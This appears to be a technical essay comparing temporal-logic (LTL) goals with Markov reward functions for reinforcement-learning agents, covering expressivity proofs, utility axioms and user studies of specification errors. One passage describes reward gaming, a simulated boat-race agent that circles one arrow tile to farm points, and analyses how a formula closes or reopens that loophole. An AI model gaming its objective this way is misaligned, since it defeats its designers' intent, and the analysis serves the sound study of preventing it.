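Discounting is the main obstacle to turning formulas into rewards. Turning rewards into a formula can fail for a simpler reason, which is that a formula cannot strictly rank three outcomes when chance plays no part. Suppose a robot can choose among three plans, which are certain to deliver two parcels, one parcel and none. Rewards that add up to 2, 1 and 0 rank the plans by deliveries. No LTL formula can do this, because each plan leads to a single trajectory that either satisfies the formula or violates it, giving a satisfaction probability of 1 or 0. If the formula ranks two parcels strictly above one, the one-parcel plan has probability 0, and no plan can rank below it. Subramani and colleagues prove this using a world with one state and three actions, where each plan repeats one action forever.

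A designer can get a third level by adding a coin to the world. Suppose a fair coin lands before the robot starts, and "one" and "two" mean that the robot has delivered at least that many parcels. The formula

F two or (heads and F one)

has satisfaction probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three plans, and a biased coin would put the middle plan at any other level. But this requires a real coin, so the designer has changed the world as well as the formula. Another option is to give one point for satisfying F one and another for satisfying F two. The agent then maximises a sum of two satisfaction probabilities, which is a reward scheme that uses formulas as its parts.

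### Returns above a threshold

A formula can't reproduce every level of a return, but it might still express a single cut-off, such as "the return is at least 1". Whether it can depends on the discount factor. Suppose each step brings a reward of 0 or 1, and let p mean that the current step brings a 1. With γ = 0.5, the return is at least 1 exactly when the trajectory satisfies

p or X G p.

A reward on the first step is worth 1. Without it, the robot can reach a total of 1 only by getting a reward on every later step, because those rewards are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to exactly 1.

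With γ = 0.9, no formula expresses the same cut-off, because of what a machine would have to store to check it. The machine would need the *shortfall*, the return that the robot still has to collect, measured as if the next step were the first. The shortfall starts at 1. If it is g and the next reward is r, it becomes (g − r) ÷ 0.9. The robot has succeeded once the shortfall is 0 or less, and has failed once it is above 10, the largest return that future rewards can give.

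If the first step brings no reward, the shortfall rises to 10/9. After the second step it is 100/81 without a reward and 10/81 with one. Each further step multiplies the denominator by 9 and nothing cancels, so the shortfall never takes the same value twice. Some sequences of rewards keep the outcome open forever, so there are infinitely many possible shortfalls. An automaton needs a different state for each of them, because with γ = 0.9 the future return can take every value from 0 to 10, and some of those values cover the smaller of two shortfalls but not the larger. No finite automaton has enough states, and every LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so no LTL formula can express this condition.

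The case γ = 0.5 works because dividing by 0.5 means doubling, so a shortfall that starts as a whole number remains one. While the outcome is open, the shortfall can only be 1 or 2, so a machine with four states is enough. A finite automaton is also enough for γ = 1/3, 1/4 and so on, if the rewards and the cut-off are whole numbers. Some goals with a finite automaton still have no LTL formula, such as Wolper's even-step goal, whose automaton has two memory states. This rarely matters in practice, because reinforcement learning mostly uses discount factors such as 0.9 and 0.99, and the argument about denominators also rules out a finite automaton for 0.99.

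### Two rooms and two doors

Markov rewards also have limits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward function can express for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories.

One of their examples is an "exclusive or" task. The version here follows an adaptation by Subramani and colleagues, but adds doors. A robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both lead to the other room. The robot must use different doors in the two rooms, but it doesn't matter which door it uses where. Of the four policies that always use the same door in a given room, "left in A, right in B" and "right in A, left in B" are good, and the other two are bad.

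A Markov reward function assigns four numbers, one for each door in each room. At every step the robot is equally likely to be in A or B, so its expected reward is the average of the numbers for the door it chooses in A and the door it chooses in B. Together, the two good policies use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two bad ones. The good pair's returns therefore have the same sum as the bad pair's, so the good policies can't both have higher returns than the bad ones.

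If propositions can describe actions as well as states, an LTL formula for the task is short:

G(left → X right) and G(right → X left).

A reward machine can do it too, by remembering the last door and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches.

Rewards are enough if the designer needs only one good policy. Rewards of 1 for the left door in A and the right door in B, and 0 for the others, make "left in A, right in B" the best policy. But if the left door in A jams, the reward maximiser has to use the right door there and still chooses the right door in B for its reward, which is a bad policy. An agent with the formula would switch to the left door in B.

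*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also gives an efficient algorithm for cases where the designer knows the environment. The algorithm determines whether a Markov reward function exists for a given task, and constructs one if it does.

In another of its counterexamples, the only acceptable policy stays in the first of two states forever, but must also choose a particular action in the second state, which it never enters. No reward function can enforce this second requirement. Neither can a formula, because policies that differ only in a state they never visit produce the same trajectory. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) excludes such tasks by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

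### A comparison of seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including LTL, Markov rewards, reward machines and long-run average reward. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can, including rankings with ties.

This standard is stricter than one that requires preserving only the best policies, but more lenient in that the designer may choose a new formula or new rewards for each environment, with full knowledge of its transition probabilities.

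Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, because a reward machine with a single state gives out Markov rewards. This is the only case among these four formalisms where one can express everything another can. The table gives four rankings that separate the formalisms. Here, "reward machines" are discounted, and "average reward" uses rewards that depend only on the current step.

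| Ranking of policies | Markov rewards | Reward machines | Average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three certain outcomes in strict order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never taking the stairs comes first, and all other policies tie | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One of two routes to the same final room comes first | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Using different doors in the two rooms comes first | No | Yes | No | Yes |

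A robot on a landing moves onto the stairs with probability α at each time step and then stays there. Under the formula G(not stairs), α = 0 is best and all other values of α tie, because even a tiny risk at every time step eventually puts the robot on the stairs.

Discounted rewards can't produce this ranking. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each step on the landing, the expected return is 100 for α = 0, about 91 for α = 0.001 and 99.99 for α = 0.000001. Under any other reward, the return would still change gradually as α approaches 0, because a very small α matters only in the distant future, which is heavily discounted. So if all positive values of α had the same return, α = 0 would have that return too. This holds even if rewards depend on the past, as they do in reward machines. The long-run average reward can produce the ranking, because it is 1 for α = 0 and 0 for every other α.

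This separation is narrower than it sounds. Rewarding each step on the landing makes staying there the best policy, so a designer who only wants the robot to stay can use either language. Discounted rewards don't reproduce the ties, but many designers wouldn't want those anyway.

In the third row, two routes lead to a room where the robot stays forever. Average reward can't favour the upper route, because the first few steps don't affect the average. A Markov reward of 1 for taking the upper route can favour it, and so can the formula F upper.

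The table also helps show that reward machines and LTL can each express something the other can't. Discounted reward machines can't reproduce even the simple goal G(not stairs), so they look weaker if the two are compared only on yes-or-no goals over infinite trajectories. But LTL can't reproduce a reward machine that gives 2, 1 and 0 for three certain outcomes. A reward machine's automaton can also track whether a step is even or odd, so the machine can reward check-ins at even steps, a pattern that no LTL formula can specify. Subramani and colleagues point out that such negative results carry over to policies with memory, because a ranking of all policies contains a ranking of the memoryless ones.

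One formalism in the comparison can express all four, because it lets the designer assign any number to each whole trajectory. The agent then maximises the average of that number. Discounted returns, long-run averages and truth values can all be assigned this way.

Subramani and colleagues prove that a single Markov reward function is enough to get all this freedom, provided the designer can apply an arbitrary function to each trajectory's return before averaging. For example, suppose ten different steps are possible, with rewards from 0 to 9, and γ = 0.01. A trajectory that starts with rewards of 3, 7 and 5 has a return of 3.0705…, and the later digits record the rest. Because the return identifies the trajectory, the designer's function can turn it into any score, including the truth value of a formula. This needs infinite precision, so it is impractical, but it shows that a stream of single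 numbers can carry all the information. The restrictions come from adding the numbers up and averaging the totals. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can efficiently optimise the formalisms at the top of their ordering.

### Both agents maximise expected utility

Giving each outcome a number and maximising the average is the standard model of rational choice in economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 says when an agent's preferences fit it. The theorem concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and it has four axioms:

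- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

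An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An LTL agent fits this model. Its outcomes are trajectories, and its utility function is the formula's truth value, 1 or 0, so it obeys all four axioms. Three policies that satisfy the formula with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.5 illustrate continuity. Choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the last with probability 0.2 satisfies the formula with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is as good as the middle policy. The parcel example used a coin in the same way, to make one parcel as good as an even chance between two parcels and none.

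A designer who finds the axioms too restrictive therefore gains nothing by switching from rewards to a formula. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared. It asks how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale, as a reward function requires. But a formula also makes any two policies comparable, because each policy has some probability of satisfying it.

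Independence rules out some more practical aims. Suppose a manager wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the probability of a fall is at most 5%. A slow policy delivers four parcels with no risk of a fall, and a quick one delivers ten with an 8% risk. The quick policy is over the limit, so the manager prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot works or stays safely in the hall. The slow policy then delivers two parcels on average with no risk, and the quick one delivers five with a 4% risk, which is within the limit. The manager now prefers the quick policy, although the coin toss is the same for both policies. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form to show that objectives with constraints can violate independence. No utility function over trajectories matches the manager's preferences, so neither does any reward function, reward machine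 or formula.

Penalties for risk raise a related problem. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the objective is the mean total minus k times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1, with no variance, which is better if k is above 2. A memoryless policy can't choose this way, yet Markov rewards never require memory for a best policy. In this example, including the first result in the state removes the need for memory. But variance depends on how all the possible totals are spread, so a general preference for low variance still isn't an average of scores for single trajectories.

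According to Subramani and colleagues, Skalse and Abate (2023) showed that Markov rewards can't express some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what could happen. One example is always being able to return to base, which LTL can't express either.

The fault may lie with the two languages for failing to express such aims, or with the aims themselves. Subramani and colleagues themselves ask how much a designer gains from formalisms beyond utility functions over trajectories, if reasonable preferences should satisfy independence and continuity. The manager's change of mind looks odd when the coin toss is the only difference. But regulators and insurers often limit the overall probability of an accident, which is a property of the agent's policy as a whole.

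### When a utility splits into rewards

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The four axioms don't quite establish this. They provide a utility function, and the designer could define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility. But this change can depend on everything that happened before, so the reward need not be Markov.

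Bowling and colleagues found the missing condition, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. It concerns what happens to a preference when the same step t comes before both alternatives. Write u for utility, and let A and B be two finite sequences of steps. The condition is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. An earlier step may weaken the agent's preference between A and B or remove it, but may never reverse it or create one out of nothing. If γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides between A and B, the agent doesn't care whether the extra step comes before A or before B, even if this delays something it wants very much.

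They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

with a utility of 0 for the empty sequence. Applying this equation to each step in turn gives a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the γ values of all earlier steps. The usual discounted return is the special case in which γ(t) is the same for every step.

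The "eventually" goal, F goal, passes the test. Let u be 1 for a finite sequence that visits the goal and 0 for one that doesn't. If step t reaches the goal, the utility is 1 whatever follows, so r(t) = 1 and γ(t) = 0. Otherwise, the utility equals that of the remaining sequence, so r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1. Simple safety goals and "until" goals also pass if we read them on finite sequences and, for safety goals, shift the utility so that the empty sequence has a utility of 0.

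| Goal | Step | Reward | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F goal | Reaches the goal | 1 | 0 |
| | Any other step | 0 | 1 |
| G(not stairs) | Reaches the stairs | −1 | 0 |
| | Any other step | 0 | 1 |
| (not server room) U badge | Gets the badge | 1 | 0 |
| | Enters the server room without it | 0 | 0 |
| | Any other step | 0 | 1 |

No constant discount factor works for any of these goals, because some steps need γ = 0 and others need γ = 1. The failures of discounting in the previous section come from using one number, such as 0.99, for both. Setting γ to 0 effectively ends the task, so the table is equivalent to undiscounted rewards in a task that ends once the outcome is certain. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with showing that a fixed discount factor can't capture all the preferences we might consider rational.

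The match isn't perfect when chance is involved. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if it does at least as well at every run length above some threshold. Suppose one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5 at each step and another with probability 0.1. Both reach it eventually with probability 1, so the LTL agent is indifferent. But after any number of steps, the first policy is more likely to have reached the goal, so their rule ranks it higher. If one policy has a strictly higher probability of satisfying F goal, their rule always ranks that policy higher, so it differs from the LTL ordering only by breaking some ties in favour of speed.

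The parcel job, F(parcel and F office), fails the test. Suppose sequence A visits the office and sequence B stays in the hall. Neither contains a pick-up, so both have a utility of 0. If a step t that picks up the parcel is added to the front of each, A satisfies the formula and B doesn't, so their utilities become 1 and 0. Adding t creates a preference where there was none, which no value of γ(t) allows. If each step also records the state of the automaton, the job passes, because going to the office while carrying the parcel is then a different step from going there without it.

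The two-door task fails the condition more dramatically. After the left door, the robot should prefer the right door to the left, and after the right door, it should prefer the left. The condition doesn't allow a preference to reverse depending on which door came first.

The theorem does not cover goals that never finish, because it applies only to preferences between finite sequences, and no finite sequence determines whether G F base is true. We can still try the equation on whole trajectories. Adding a step at the front never changes whether the robot returns to base infinitely often, so u(t, then A) must equal u(A) both when u(A) is 0 and when it is 1. This forces r(t) = 0 and γ(t) = 1 for every step. The equation then holds, but the rewards add up to 0 whether the robot keeps returning to base or never goes there.

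## Why are temporal logic goals often called unnatural for agents?

Many researchers find LTL formulas a poor fit for agents or for the people who instruct them, even when LTL can express the goal. Their complaints include that a formula gives an agent no credit for partial success and that people make many mistakes with the logic. Several of their complaints also apply to reward functions.

### Nine parcels out of ten

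When a temporal logic goal is scored only as true or false, a robot that must deliver ten parcels gets the same score for delivering nine as for delivering none. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, object to this mainly because it slows learning. The agent often gets its first reward only after completing the whole task by luck, and until then it can't tell which of its attempts were better.

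The simplest reply is to use several formulas. If the agent earns one point for each of the formulas F d₁ to F d₁₀ that it satisfies, where dᵢ means that parcel i has arrived, then delivering nine parcels earns nine points. But if some parcels matter more than others, the designer has to choose numerical weights, which formulas were supposed to make unnecessary.

Ranking the formulas removes the need to weight them. The robot could first maximise the probability of never falling, and use deliveries only to break ties. But if staying in the hall reduces the risk of a fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001, the robot will stay there however many parcels are waiting.

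Adalat and Belardinelli instead use a quantitative version of LTLf, the logic for finite episodes, in which each proposition has a truth value between 0 and 1 in each state. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, and the value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values. Fφ takes the highest value that φ reaches from now to the end of the episode, and Gφ takes the lowest.

If "delivered" stands for the share of parcels delivered, then F delivered has the value 0.9 when nine of ten parcels arrive and 0 when none do. But if the designer uses ten true-or-false propositions and joins F d₁ to F d₁₀ with "and", the result is the smallest of the ten values, so nine parcels still score 0. The formula can give partial credit only if the labels themselves have degrees. G has a similar weakness because it takes the smallest value over time. A robot whose balance drops to 0.3 once and is perfect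 for the rest of the hour gets the same 0.3 for G balanced as a robot that stays at 0.3 all hour.

One program turns each temporal logic formula into a *reward monitor*, a finite machine that also stores the highest and lowest values so far. At every step, the monitor outputs the formula's current value as a reward, so the agent gets feedback long before it finishes the task.

Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in 12 simulated environments against true-or-false monitors and the environments' hand-written rewards. They scored the agents on a separate measure of task completion that the agents never saw. The table gives the average for half of the environments.

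| Environment | Hand-written rewards | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| Pendulum | 74% | 45% | 72% |
| Taxi | 71% | 47% | 53% |
| Lunar Lander | 57% | 43% | 46% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61% | 27% | 29% |
| Frozen Lake | 59% | 62% | 59% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, but most of the improvement came from Acrobot and Pendulum, where the agent has to swing something upwards and height is an obvious measure of partial success. The two monitors were less than four points apart in seven environments. The hand-written rewards beat the quantitative monitor in nine environments. Degrees of truth can help a great deal when a task has a natural scale, but in these tests they seldom made formulas better training signals than ordinary rewards.

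### Waiting forever

The goal Fp ("eventually p") does not penalise any finite delay, because an agent may make p true at any future time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) read "eventually" the same way in *General agents contain world models*.

A robot's world has two states, "undelivered" and "delivered". In the first, the robot can deliver, which always works, or wait, which changes nothing. The goal is F delivered. If the robot delivers now, it succeeds with probability 1. If it waits, it can still deliver at the next step, so its best probability of success is still 1. The two actions therefore have equal value at every step, and a robot that always picks an action with the highest value can wait forever and satisfy the formula with probability 0.

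The LTL agent, as defined so far, avoids this because it chooses a whole policy, and "always wait" satisfies the goal with probability 0. Delivering at step 1 and at step one million are both optimal, but never delivering isn't.

The problem returns if the robot makes a new plan at each step. It can plan to "wait once, then deliver", and then make the same plan again at the next step. The robot can avoid this by sticking to its first plan or by tossing a fair coin at every tie. With the coin, the chance of k waits in a row is 0.5ᵏ, and the robot waits only once on average. The tie disappears if waiting carries any risk. If the robot has a 0.001 chance of breaking down for good during each wait, delivering now succeeds with probability 1 and waiting once lowers this to 0.999, so the LTL agent delivers immediately.

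In a world with infinitely many states, waiting can be better than delivering at every step. Suppose a delivery after k steps of preparation succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1/(k + 1), which gives 0.9, 0.95, 0.967 and so on. Another step of preparation always raises the probability of success, so no policy is best, and a robot that keeps preparing as long as its chances improve never delivers.

A deadline makes the robot act. Under "delivered within ten steps", the robot can still wait nine times without penalty, but a tenth wait would lower its probability of success from 1 to 0. Once it has missed the deadline, it has no reason to deliver late. A deadline can also make the robot take risks. If a safe route takes 12 steps and an eight-step route has a 0.3 chance of a fall, the robot takes the eight-step route, because its probability of success is 0.7 on that route and 0 on the safe one.

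In discounted versions of LTL, "eventually p" loses value with every step that p is delayed. With a factor of 0.99 per step, delivering now is worth 0.99 and waiting one step is worth 0.98, so the robot delivers now. In the preparation example, it stops preparing after two steps, because that is worth 0.99² × 0.967 ≈ 0.947, compared with 0.941 for one step and 0.946 for three. It then fails one time in thirty, although more preparation could have made failure as unlikely as the designer wished.

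The designer can also keep the formula unchanged and tell the robot to choose the policy with the shortest expected time from among those with the highest satisfaction probability. In the two-state world, the robot then delivers immediately. This rule does not lower the probability of success, but it only breaks exact ties, so the robot would still take a million-step detour to improve its chances by one in a million.

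### Goals that never get a verdict

A manager can never establish whether the robot has met the goal G F base ("keep coming back to the base"), however long they watch it. Alechina and Logan suggest that LTL on finite paths is arguably better suited to reinforcement learning, where episodes end.

However, an agent can act without a verdict on whether it has met its goal. With a model of its world, it can work out before its first step that going back and forth to the base forever will succeed with probability 1. The same difficulty arises with long-run average reward, which nobody can observe either. It is less of a problem with discounted rewards, because the distant future hardly affects the return.

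A designer who wants something observable can require the robot to visit the base at least once every 100 steps. But a single visit that is one step late violates the goal permanently, even if every later visit is on time.

Ending the episode can also change the goal, because F G p then depends only on whether p holds at the last step. One of Adalat and Belardinelli's formulas for balancing a pole on a cart is F G reach_goal, so an agent that reaches the goal only at the last step scores as well as one that has been there throughout.

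### Who decides what counts as the office?

A formula such as G(not harm) is only as good as the definition of "harm". A critic can say that all the difficult work is in writing this definition, and that the formula adds very little.

In practice, reward functions, like temporal logic goals, rely on propositions that somebody has to define first. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked experts to write rewards for a creature in a grid. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of truth values for "hungry" and "thirsty". In *Goals vs. Rewards* (2025), Rani, Booth and Sreedharan had people assign points to an action taken while some fact was true, such as leaving the task while "the robot is holding the suitcase".

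In principle, a reward function doesn't need propositions, because a model trained on people's preferences can map a camera image directly to a number without anyone defining "harm". The human judgement is then in the preferences, which may also be wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, and warns that the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Agents can also learn the labels for a formula from data, so learning from data isn't clearly an advantage of rewards.

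One remaining difference is that a true-or-false label needs a sharp boundary, while a reward can change gradually as the robot approaches the top of the stairs. The graded labels of quantitative logic remove this difference, but the designer then has to choose the grades.

### People reading and writing formulas

Supporters of temporal logic often say that people can easily understand it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

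Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested people's understanding of LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*. Their project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They asked participants, all of whom had encountered LTL before, to translate short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas.

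| Participants | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

The students' most common mistake when writing formulas was to leave out a G, so a rule for all times became a rule for one moment. When reading formulas, half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 forgot that U requires its second event to happen.

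Some participants wrote G(red) U (not red), apparently combining "always" and "until" as one might in English. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, since a light that stays on forever can't also go off. Strictly, it is true if the light is off at the start, because G(red) then never has to hold.

These error rates are probably higher than for typical formulas. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round with 90 students, and asked the 2021 students to check only the syntax of their answers, not the meaning.

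Siu and colleagues set a harder task with signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical conditions to LTL. They showed specifications for a team in a simulated game of capture the flag to 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. For each specification, participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win and, if not, whether no plan could satisfy it or some plans that satisfied it could lose.

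On average, participants answered 45% of 30 questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, and were right about most of the valid ones but wrong about most of those that allowed a loss. Presenting the specifications in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were about as confident when wrong as when right.

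The best reply is that people can have help with this check. If a model of the game is available, a program can search for a plan that satisfies the specification but still loses. Siu and colleagues themselves suggest showing users example plans alongside a specification, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. Neither remedy helps without a model of the environment, and in reinforcement learning there usually isn't one.

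### People writing rewards

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to design an agent that would spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The agent could eat only at the food, and only when it wasn't thirsty. At each step it had a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty, and then had to return to the water. The obvious reward function gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

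Fifty-three percent submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. While 83% of the submissions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step without risking the walk to the food. The rewards still look sensible as a ranking of the four situations. About 83% of the participants judged situations one at a time in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

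How well a reward function worked also depended on the learning method. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected another they had tried that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

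Reward design outside the laboratory looks similar. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected researchers' accounts of how they had designed the rewards for eight driving publications, and all eight had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers it reviewed fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

The researchers' 28% error rate for writing formulas and the experts' 53% for writing rewards measure different things. Greenman and colleagues counted wrong translations of single sentences, whereas Booth and colleagues counted people whose final design failed in any of 12 layouts. Booth's participants had a larger problem but also more help, because they could train agents and see how they behaved. Each task also suited its language. Every English sentence in Greenman's study had an LTL translation, while "as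 many steps as possible without hunger" is a total, which is easy to express with a reward function but impossible to express in a single LTL formula.

A missing G and a reward that scores each situation by itself are both errors about time. The people who made them described the individual moment well enough.

Rani and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving the same people both kinds of task. They showed 15 people, mostly without training in AI, videos of robots at work and asked them to specify the behaviour both as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and as a reward (a table of points). In 45 attempts with each method, the participants got 18% of the goals and 47% of the reward tables right.

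The most common mistake with goals was to include facts that were true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. In a follow-up with five people, where the videos highlighted facts that became false, 73% of the goals and 67% of the reward tables were correct. In the main study, participants specified goals in a little over half the time they needed for rewards, and 87% found goals easier to specify, though they made more mistakes with goals.

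These goals described only the final state, so the results don't measure how well people write LTL. But the idea behind the suitcase mistake would have been correct in temporal logic, where F(holding and F dropped) describes the order of events. The participants seem to have thought of the job as a sequence, which is some evidence that the ideas behind LTL are natural even if its notation isn't.

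### Instructions in plain language

A language model could translate an English instruction into LTL, so the user would never have to write a formula. Rani and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because the instruction may not contain enough information to translate into either a goal or a reward function.

Greenman and colleagues used the phrase "Blue will turn on" to mean F blue, which is true if the light is on now or later. Some students instead wrote (not blue) and F blue, which requires the light to be off first. Both readings are reasonable. If someone tells a robot that is already in the office to go to the office, the first reading lets it stay where it is, while the second makes the goal impossible to satisfy. Even a perfect translator would have to guess which reading the user meant, or ask.

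Someone also has to check the translated formula, so translation replaces writing a formula with reading one. Reading produced fewer mistakes than writing in Greenman's study, but the error rate was still between 15% and 24%. Turning the formula back into English may not be enough, since Siu's participants approved bad specifications in English too. Showing the user one trajectory that satisfies the formula and one that violates it would at least reveal whether the formula requires a robot already in the office to do anything.

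### The case for formulas

Richens and colleagues chose LTL because they wanted simple, intuitive goals that we might reasonably expect an agent to achieve. These include sequences of sub-goals, and therefore instruction-following, which they consider to be what people typically want from AI agents.

In one example, a maintenance robot must fix a broken machine or alert an engineer. The repair is a fixed series of actions, each with a required result. The alternative is F(at engineer and alert). The goal joins the two with "or", and the robot chooses whichever is more likely to succeed. The instruction doesn't assign numerical values to a repair or an alert, and the formula can be written without them.

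The paper's goals use only "now", "next" and "eventually", combined in sequence or with "or". This avoids the complaint about verdicts, because success can always be observed in finite time, but it also excludes rules such as "never block the fire exit". Its proof relies on goals much more contrived than the maintenance job.

Alechina and Logan defend using temporal logic formulas to express safety rules and to guard against *reward gaming*, where an agent collects rewards in a way the designer didn't intend. In a simulated boat race, the agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It learns to move back and forth over the same tile without going round the course.

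They replace the reward with a formula in four parts, one for each arrow. The first part is

G(up → X((not up) U right)),

where "up" and "right" mean that the boat is on the tile with that arrow. After touching the "up" tile, the boat must reach the "right" tile before it touches "up" again. The other parts continue from "right" to "down", from "down" to "left" and from "left" to "up", so a boat that touches any arrow has to keep going round forever. Moving back and forth over one tile violates the formula.

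However, a boat that never touches an arrow satisfies all four parts, because each part applies only after the boat has touched one. An LTL agent could therefore stay at the start and satisfy the formula with probability 1. Adding the clause F up fixes this. Without that clause, the formula replaces one loophole with another, although a designer can find the new one by reading the formula, without training an agent.

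### Goals as models

The essay *On Goal-Models* describes utility functions as "global but shallow", because they score every possible world on fairly simple features. This objection applies to both formulas and rewards. The essay proposes thinking of a goal as a *goal-model*, which is like a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be.

The essay's example is an architect who wants to build a great cathedral. The architect knows in detail how the parts should fit together, but may have no meaningful answer to how far a given cathedral falls short, or whether a 60% chance of one cathedral is better than an 80% chance of another. Architects work towards their ideal by correcting whatever doesn't match it, much as a guided rocket adjusts its course.

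LTL is open to the same criticism as rewards, because a formula also evaluates every trajectory using a short list of propositions and requires the agent to compare probabilities of success. But a formula resembles a goal-model in one way, since it describes what should happen instead of assigning a reward to each step.

The essay describes the idea as not yet fully formed, and its author admits to not knowing exactly what a world-model is. A comment below it gives the *decision transformer* as a concrete example. This model learns from recorded behaviour to predict an agent's next action, given that the agent goes on to succeed. A robot can act on these predictions without a utility function, but the comment points out that the predicted action isn't always the one most likely to lead to success.

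Suppose we have records of 100 robots that had to reach the office. Ninety took a passage near the stairs and 72 of them (80%) arrived, while the other ten took a detour and all arrived. A model that chooses each route as often as the successful robots did will take the passage 88% of the time, because 72 of the 82 successful robots used it. An LTL agent with the goal F office would take the detour if these records reflect the true probabilities.

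## What must an agent know about its world to achieve many temporal logic goals?

An agent can learn to achieve a single goal without learning its environment's transition probabilities, an approach called *model-free*. Chang and Bansal's algorithm, for example, stores none of these probabilities. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued more broadly that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no other model.

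Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any agent that is good at many goals contains a *world model*, an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Someone who knows only which action the agent takes for each goal can calculate this approximation.

### The agent and its goals

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see the current state, and its policy is deterministic. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out the stairs in the earlier examples unless somebody carries the robot back up after a fall.

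Suppose a sticky door separates a hall from an office. When a robot at the door pushes it, the robot gets into the office with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays at the door. The robot can always walk back from the office.

Like the maintenance robot's job, each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". A sub-goal is a set of states the robot must reach or actions it must take now, next or eventually.

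Inside a sequence, "eventually" is stricter than F. Let "push" mean that the robot pushes at the door. F(push and X office) is true if any push ever succeeds, so the robot can satisfy it with probability 1 by pushing until the door opens. In a sequence, only the first push counts:

(not push) U (push and X office).

The probability of satisfying this formula is 0.3 because the robot can't make up for bad luck by trying again, a restriction the proof depends on.

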